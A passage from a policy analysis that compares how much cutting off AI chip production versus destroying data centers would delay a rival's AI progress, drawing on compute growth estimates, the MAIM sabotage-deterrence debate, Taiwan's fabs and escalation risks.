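By the same calculation, with a nine-month doubling time, suddenly losing data centers that hold half of installed compute causes a delay of 9 months at first, which shrinks to 2.9 months after a year. A lasting loss of half of chip flow causes no delay on the first day, but the delay grows to 4.7 months after a year and approaches 9 months in the long run. The two delays are equal after nine months, at about 3.7 months each. Losing data centers would therefore delay a project more if it needs its computing power within a few months, while a lasting loss of production would delay it more over a longer horizon. A chip outage that ends after three months always causes a shorter delay than the loss of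 half of installed compute.

AI chip designers could partly offset a lasting loss of logic chips by outbidding phone makers for production, but this would do little to replace lost memory or packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, compared with more than 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

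### Losing both at once

A company that loses a data center has to replace its chips from the same supply of new chips that everyone else is using to expand. With a nine-month doubling time, the world adds about 8 percent to its installed compute each month. Replacing a tenth of installed compute would take the world's entire chip output for more than five weeks, and replacing half would take over five months.

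Losing data centers is therefore much worse if chip deliveries stop too. In the table below, half of installed compute disappears on the day a three-month stop in deliveries begins. After the three months, production returns to its old trend.

| Loss | Delay when deliveries resume | Delay a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Half of installed compute, with chips still arriving | 6.6 months | 2.2 months |
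| Three months of chip flow, with data centers unharmed | 3.0 months | 1.1 months |
| Both | 12.0 months | 3.6 months |

The separate delays add up to 9.6 months, but the two losses together cause a 12-month delay. The combined delay is longer because no new chips arrive during the three-month stop to start replacing the destroyed ones. A year later, most of the extra delay is gone. If the stop had shifted the whole growth path, the world would still be well behind, since the replacements would also arrive more slowly.

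A single company with first claim on new chips could recover much faster than the world as a whole. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than the largest known data center contains. A company could in principle refill such a site from one supplier's output in less than three months, if it had a usable building and software that ran on those chips. But the customers who had ordered the chips would have to wait.

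### Chips in transit, old chips and electricity

The model includes no delay between a missing chip and its effect on data centers. A finished wafer takes about 10 weeks to become a sold chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) then allows another 1.5 to 6 months, with a median of about three months, before the chip is running. A gap in finished wafers would therefore reach data centers about five months later.

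Chips already on their way delay the gap but don't shrink it, because their buyers were going to install them anyway. Buyers can make up some time by installing chips faster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Cutting a month from installation would bring every later chip into use a month sooner and cancel a third of the delay from a three-month stop, though a company that has already made this improvement can't make it again.

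Stocks of finished chips help more in a supply gap if they aren't already promised to buyers. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia normally ships its finished chips within about three months, so most of that stock is probably not a reserve.

The model also leaves out chip failures. These make little difference when supply is normal, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* shows that chips from the last two years make up most of the total. With a nine-month doubling time, their share would be 84 percent. Failures matter slightly more when no new chips arrive to replace the broken ones. If 4 percent of chips failed each year, failures during a three-month stop in supply would add about four days to the delay.

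Companies can also keep old hardware running for longer. CNAS reports that Meta decided to do this at some older data centers because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. Across the whole industry, this would help only a little, because chips more than four years old would make up less than 3 percent of installed compute.

A company that is waiting for electricity loses little if its chips arrive late. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that chips sit in warehouses if the grid can't power them. In late 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI said in early 2026 that its main limit had shifted from power to chips. Builders could also use a gap in chip supply to finish more data centers, so that later chips could start work as soon as they arrived.

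Because of the same limit, the model understates how much losing data centers would slow growth. It assumes that every new chip has somewhere to run, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. After a large loss of buildings and power equipment, replacement chips could arrive long before there was anywhere to run them.

### Moving chips from customers to research

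An AI company can protect its research by taking computing power from its customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a company with that split lost a fifth of its compute, the formula would give a delay of 2.9 months. But the company could cut the compute it uses to serve customers by 40 percent and leave R&D untouched. It might not be able to do this for long, because it would lose revenue it needed to buy more chips.

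Anthropic had proportionally less customer capacity to redirect because it spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Cloud companies also run some AI models on their own behalf. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have required up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI may have been unable to redirect that compute.

A company could also rent chips from others. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 40 to 50 percent of all those running. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. Developers can also rent from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The first site alone had about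 a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

This reserve is likely to shrink. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple the amount they have each year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 percent of the total, leaving few other users to outbid.

### Training, experiments and serving users

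A shortage affects customer services first, because each request needs computing power when the user makes it. Companies can respond with higher prices, tighter usage limits or smaller models. Anthropic tightened its limits at busy hours in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so there was already little spare capacity.

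Newer chips may add more capacity for serving users than measuring them in H100-equivalents would show. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. A gap in deliveries of the newest chips could therefore reduce this capacity by more than the model predicts.

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs for its models. Experiments are easier to cut because researchers can drop the least promising ones first, so losing a fifth of the chips should reduce their progress by less than a fifth. Larger losses would be harder to absorb because researchers would have to give up experiments they consider important.

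Final training runs are less flexible, but they use a minority of R&D compute, so a company can often keep one going by pausing experiments. Companies have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the flow of new chips is growing now. Without new chips, they could keep increasing it for a while by giving training a larger share of their existing chips.

Better software would reduce the delay further. If software tripled the useful computing power of each chip every year while hardware grew 2.5-fold, total useful computing power would grow 7.5-fold a year, doubling about every four months. A three-month stop in chip deliveries would then delay progress by about 1.4 months, because software would keep improving while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

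The threefold figure is only an illustration, and software progress is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. Researchers also need chips to find and test better methods. A gap of a few weeks would probably barely slow their work, but a gap of a year could slow software progress as well as hardware growth.

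## Would a state seeking delay gain more from disrupting chip supply than data centers?

A lasting loss of chip production could delay a rival's AI project more than the loss of its data centers, but only if it came well before the project needed the chips. For a project within a few months of its goal, the chips already running matter far more than new ones. An attack that delayed the project by a year or more would probably lead to war with a nuclear power. A disruption small enough to pass for an accident would delay it by days.

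### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for slowing AI through sabotage concentrates on data centers. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect the first state with superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to gain a military lead that its rivals could not overcome, so they think a rival that detected such a project would sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead alone.

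MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. A state can deter a nuclear attack by threatening revenge, even though revenge would not undo the damage. A threat to stop an AI project is only as strong as the attacker's ability to stop it, so the length of the delay matters a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, questions in *Refining MAIM* whether sabotage can really deny a rival progress.

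*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) will slow AI by six months or more. The estimate treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and multiplies the probabilities of three claims. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent). The second is that China then sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent). The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent). Each probability assumes that the earlier claims hold.

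These are one analyst's guesses, but the six-month threshold is a useful benchmark. AI chip deliveries would have to stop worldwide for six months to delay the growth of AI computing by six months.

### Taiwan's fabs

American companies can build data centers in dozens of states, but nearly all their AI processors come from TSMC, whose main fabs are on an island that China claims. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, early 2025), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that American policy had made this dependence more dangerous. As long as Chinese companies needed TSMC, China had a strong reason to leave it alone. American export controls forced those companies to make do with chips from SMIC, so China now has less to lose if TSMC stops production.

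A year later, Thompson went further in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, writing that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC out of action.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, see a similar danger. They think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still go back to Taiwan for packaging. Once American plants no longer need Taiwan, an attack on the island would do less to slow American AI, so a Chinese government that thought it was falling irrevocably behind might want to act before then. Xi Jinping has also ordered the Chinese military to be ready for an invasion by 2027.

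Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, and they don't predict an invasion. They list several reasons for restraint. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its military's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think Americans are exaggerating how close they are to human-level AI. China has put much of its effort into using AI in robots and other applications.

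*Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives chips an even smaller role. It responds to strategists who wanted the United States or Taiwan to threaten to destroy the fabs if China invaded. It argues that China wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed, and that a government that chose to invade would already have accepted the economic cost. If that's right, TSMC did little to protect Taiwan in the past and adds little to the danger now. But the article dates from around 2023, before American politicians began talking about AI as a race that one side could win outright.

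The Council on Foreign Relations also says destroying the fabs would be unnecessary. They depend on American and allied companies for equipment and maintenance, so the United States could make them useless to an occupier by withholding that support.

The United States already restricts China's chip supply through export controls. These are by far the most common way for one state to limit another's chips, and they require no physical damage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report some signs that they work. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, delayed a model because it didn't have enough.

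Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judged that Chinese AI models were only a few months behind American ones in August 2025. China's large disadvantage in chips had delayed its models only slightly, perhaps partly because a follower can learn from the leader's methods and products. A leader that lost its chips would have nobody ahead to copy, so the same shortage could delay it for longer.

### A model of strikes on AI computing

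A quantitative model published in 2026 compares attacks on data centers with attacks on chip production. Delaney mentored its author, so it is not an independent check on his views. The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed to build a superintelligence. Effective compute combines hardware and software. If a better training method halves the computing power needed for some result, effective compute doubles even without new chips.

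The simulation uses an existing forecast for the growth of AI hardware and Epoch AI's data to divide that growth between countries and sites. For software, it uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more computing power also speeds up improvements in methods. Each simulated attack removes some hardware, and the delay is how much later the country then reaches its target.

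| What the attack destroys | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of the computing power already running | Very little delay |
| Chip production | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, mainly when the attack comes early |
| Both | Similar peak delay, but later attacks remain effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new computing power every month | Much longer delay |

In every scenario, attacks in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. The author concludes that a state should expect to gain between one and five years by using force, and should not count on stopping a determined rival permanently.

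Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips would make little lasting difference if factories kept to their old schedule, because new chips arrive so quickly. With the nine-month doubling time from Epoch AI's latest estimate, losing 90 percent of installed compute would put growth 30 months behind at first. The delay would shrink to just under 6 months after one year and 2 months after two. The loss would therefore seriously harm a project that needed its computing power next month but barely affect one that needed it in two years.

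Losing chip production, by contrast, does damage slowly, as more and more expected chips fail to appear. By the time a project is close to superintelligence, it may already have most of the chips it needs. An attacker will therefore probably have the strongest evidence that a rival's project is dangerous when cutting off its chips does the least to delay it.

The model also includes a simple defense. After an attack, the government could reassign 90 percent of the country's surviving AI computing power to the leading company, which would use all of it for research and development. Suppose that company had been using a tenth of the country's chips and the attack destroyed half of the country's total. The company would then have 45 percent of the original total, four and a half times as many chips as before. Even if the attack destroyed 90 percent, the company would have nearly as many chips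 as it started with.

In the model, pooling the country's chips almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production. An attack on chip production alone could even backfire. If China blockaded Taiwan and frightened the American government into pooling chips, the leading American project might have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

### Which assumptions matter most

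The strong result for chip production depends on the model's assumption that the attack destroys the fabs and removes more than 90 percent of future computing power for years. The table below shows how much the length of the stoppage matters, assuming that chip deliveries fall by 90 percent and then return to their old trend, again with a nine-month doubling time.

| Length of the 90 percent cut | Delay when deliveries recover | Delay a year after that |
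|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 1.0 month |
| 1 year | 10 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 years | 24 months | 5.3 months |

The last number is probably too low, because an industry that had lost most of its fabs for three years would be unlikely to return to its old trend immediately. The first row fits the record of accidents better. Fabs have usually recovered within days or months when the building and most of the machines survived, and no accident has removed close to 90 percent of AI chip production.

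A loss lasting several years would require destroying many fabs, as replacing all of Taiwan's most advanced capacity could take four years or more. Samsung, Intel, and TSMC's plants in Arizona would still make some chips in the meantime. Assuming a loss that long is therefore reasonable for a war that wrecks Taiwan's chip industry, but not for an outage at one plant.

By contrast, the assumption that the defender keeps building could understate the delay from attacking data centers. The model's author acknowledges that investors may not want to pay for data centers that a foreign military has just shown it can hit. At least one company paused its planned investments in the Gulf after the drone strikes there. A lasting fall in purchases of AI chips would slow the growth of AI computing as much as an equal loss of production, even if no fab were damaged. Governments might replace the lost investment,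 especially if the attacks showed them how important a rival considered AI.

Pooling would probably be less effective than in the model. The surviving chips would be of several types and in different places, and the connections between them would be too slow for a single large training run. A government might also struggle to take over 90 percent of private computing power quickly, and the companies that lost it would stop earning the money that pays for new chips. But the leading project could run many separate experiments on scattered chips, so even clumsy pooling would shorten the delay.

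Software progress also affects how long the delay lasts. In the model, attacks can't undo better methods that researchers have already found, and AI systems help find new ones. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, software will improve more slowly and the missing hardware will matter for longer.

An attack on the chip supply chain would also hurt China. In the model, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its share of American and Chinese AI chip production in 2025 was only about 4 percent, according to Domino Theory's figures. These shares aren't directly comparable, because the first covers chips in use and the second covers new chips, but the gap suggests that China still gets much of its computing power from foreign chips that it imports, smuggles in or rents abroad. Thompson is right that China depends on TSMC less than the United States does,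 but China would still lose much of its own growth in computing power.

### Could it pass for an accident?

Fabs already have fires, power cuts and contaminated chemicals, so a state might hope to disrupt one without being noticed. But a disruption that looked like an ordinary accident would also cause only as much delay as an accident does. At a plant making a tenth of the world's AI chips, an outage as bad as the one caused by the 2021 Naka fire would delay the growth of AI computing by about six days. Reaching Delaney's six-month threshold would take roughly 30 such outages in quick succession.

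Owners also investigate outages closely, because they can't safely restart until they know what went wrong. Renesas identified the machine where the Naka fire began, and TSMC traced a fall in yield to an abnormal component in a batch of photoresist. Companies don't always publish what they learn, but one that found signs of sabotage could tell its government privately, so a saboteur couldn't take public silence as proof that the sabotage had gone undetected.

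A single outage might pass for bad luck, but several would be harder to explain. If a company averages one serious accident every ten years and its accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in a single year is about 1 in 6,500. Investigators would start looking for a connection well before the third accident, and would probably reexamine the first.

Real accidents do sometimes come in clusters, though. SK Hynix had two fires at the same campus within two weeks in 2026, and the report of the second did not suggest sabotage. During a crisis, a state that expected its rival to sabotage chip production could mistake an ordinary fire for an attack and retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could make attackers even harder to identify by imitating another country's methods.

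Secrecy also defeats deterrence, because a rival won't slow down out of fear of an attack it believes was an accident. To change the rival's behavior, the attacker has to let it know who was responsible and what it must do to avoid another attack. Covert disruption could at most delay the rival a little.

### Harm to everyone else

A large AI training site mostly serves one company, while a fab may serve hundreds, and AI chips are often a minority of what it makes. AI companies can outbid most other buyers, so a shortage meant to slow an AI project would probably affect phone and computer makers first, and the AI project might be among the last to run out of chips.

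A war over Taiwan would affect many more products, because the island also makes a large share of the world's older chips, which are used in cars, refrigerators, stereos and medical devices. Thompson thinks these would be harder for the United States to replace than the advanced ones. Intel is only a few years behind TSMC in the newest technology, but it abandoned its older fabs long ago, and companies have little reason to build more of them while TSMC's are cheap and already paid for. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to make anything without Taiwanese chips.

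Many of these products are made or sold in China, so an attack by the Chinese government would hurt its own exporters. It would also hurt countries that had taken no part in the AI race. The supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, several of which are American allies.

Strikes on data centers can also affect many customers, as those in the Gulf showed. But many of those customers could move to another region within days, while buyers of a destroyed fab's chips might have to wait years.

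### Escalation

MAIM assumes that a state can damage a rival's AI project without starting a larger war, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on American soil would be a far greater provocation. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expected this, it would have no reason to slow down.

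Wildeford and Delaney also find that MAIM lacks much of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but countries have not agreed how advanced an AI project must be before a rival is entitled to attack it. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. Its rival might not see the steps, because some of the work could take place in hidden or scattered data centers.

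In a reply below their article, someone who appears to be one of MAIM's authors argues that these problems are manageable and proposes a fairly clear red line: thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research without human help. Such an effort would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. Governments could agree on further limits through diplomacy. Delaney also notes that vague threats can work. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more cautious than it would be if no NATO country ever did.

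Chip supply fits this scheme badly because a red line based on automated research comes late in a project, when most of its chips are already running. To gain much time by stopping chip production, the attacker would have to act years earlier, before its rival had crossed any line both sides could recognize, and the rival would see this as an unprovoked attack on the world economy.

An attack on Taiwan would also be a reason for war, whatever its effect on AI. Delaney suggests that once fighting over the island had begun, strikes on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish. A state that targeted chip supply as the milder option could therefore end up fighting over both chips and data centers.

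Delay gained by force would also be worth less than the same delay gained by agreement, according to the 2026 modeling paper. A country that had just lost its data centers would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and concentrate on weapons and defenses. It would have little interest in using the delay to make AI safer, and it would trust the attacker even less.

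To cause a delay of several years, the attacker in the model also has to hit dozens of sites, many of them in a nuclear-armed country. The author considers this enormously difficult for the United States and almost impossible for China.

### What stocks and second sites would change

A country that could absorb the loss of a fab or a data center would give its rivals less reason to attack one. Stockpiling AI chips is a poor way to prepare for such a loss. To build a reserve of three months' deliveries, companies would have to leave those chips unused, which would delay AI computing as much as the stoppage the reserve was meant to cover. The reserve would also become outdated quickly, because at the recent rate of improvement, a buyer who waits six months gets about 22 percent more performance for the same money.

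Chips already serving customers are a better reserve than idle ones, because they earn money until an emergency, when a company can move them to research. It also makes sense for fabs to store materials and spare parts, which cost little compared with the output they protect, though they don't help if the fab is destroyed.

Second sites offer more protection against a long loss. Permanently losing a site that supplies half of a country's AI chips would eventually put the country nine months behind, compared with 1.4 months for a site that supplies a tenth. The remaining sites need their own packaging and engineers, or losing the first could stop them too.

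Such plants are expensive, and Thompson doubts that chip buyers will pay for them just to insure against a war that may never happen. He expects them to worry more about the sales they lose because TSMC can't make enough chips. Those lost sales could persuade them to help Samsung or Intel become serious competitors, which would spread production across more countries as a side effect. In his earlier article, he also wanted the American government to subsidize both Nvidia chips made by Intel and new fabs for older kinds of chip.

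Thompson's most controversial idea is to make China depend on Taiwan again. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have TSMC make their own designs, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. China would then lose more from an attack on TSMC, but it would also have better AI in the meantime. The United States moved partway toward this in January 2026, when it prepared to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared that decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

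*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers over a wider area and treating them as critical infrastructure, with protection against more than cyberattacks. Storing copies of an AI model elsewhere is cheaper, but a company that lost its training site would also need to find other chips to continue training.

Supporters of MAIM have reasons to be wary of some of these defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could withstand every kind of sabotage short of missiles, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly suggests that those who want MAIM to work might leave AI projects visible and somewhat vulnerable, and build data centers far from towns so that an attack would kill fewer people. For those who want the United States to race ahead, Delaney instead suggests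 protecting the data centers and promising severe retaliation.

Whichever side of this argument one takes, he also recommends research into ways for countries to check each other's AI projects. A government that can see its rival keeping to an agreement has less reason to attack the rival's fabs or data centers.
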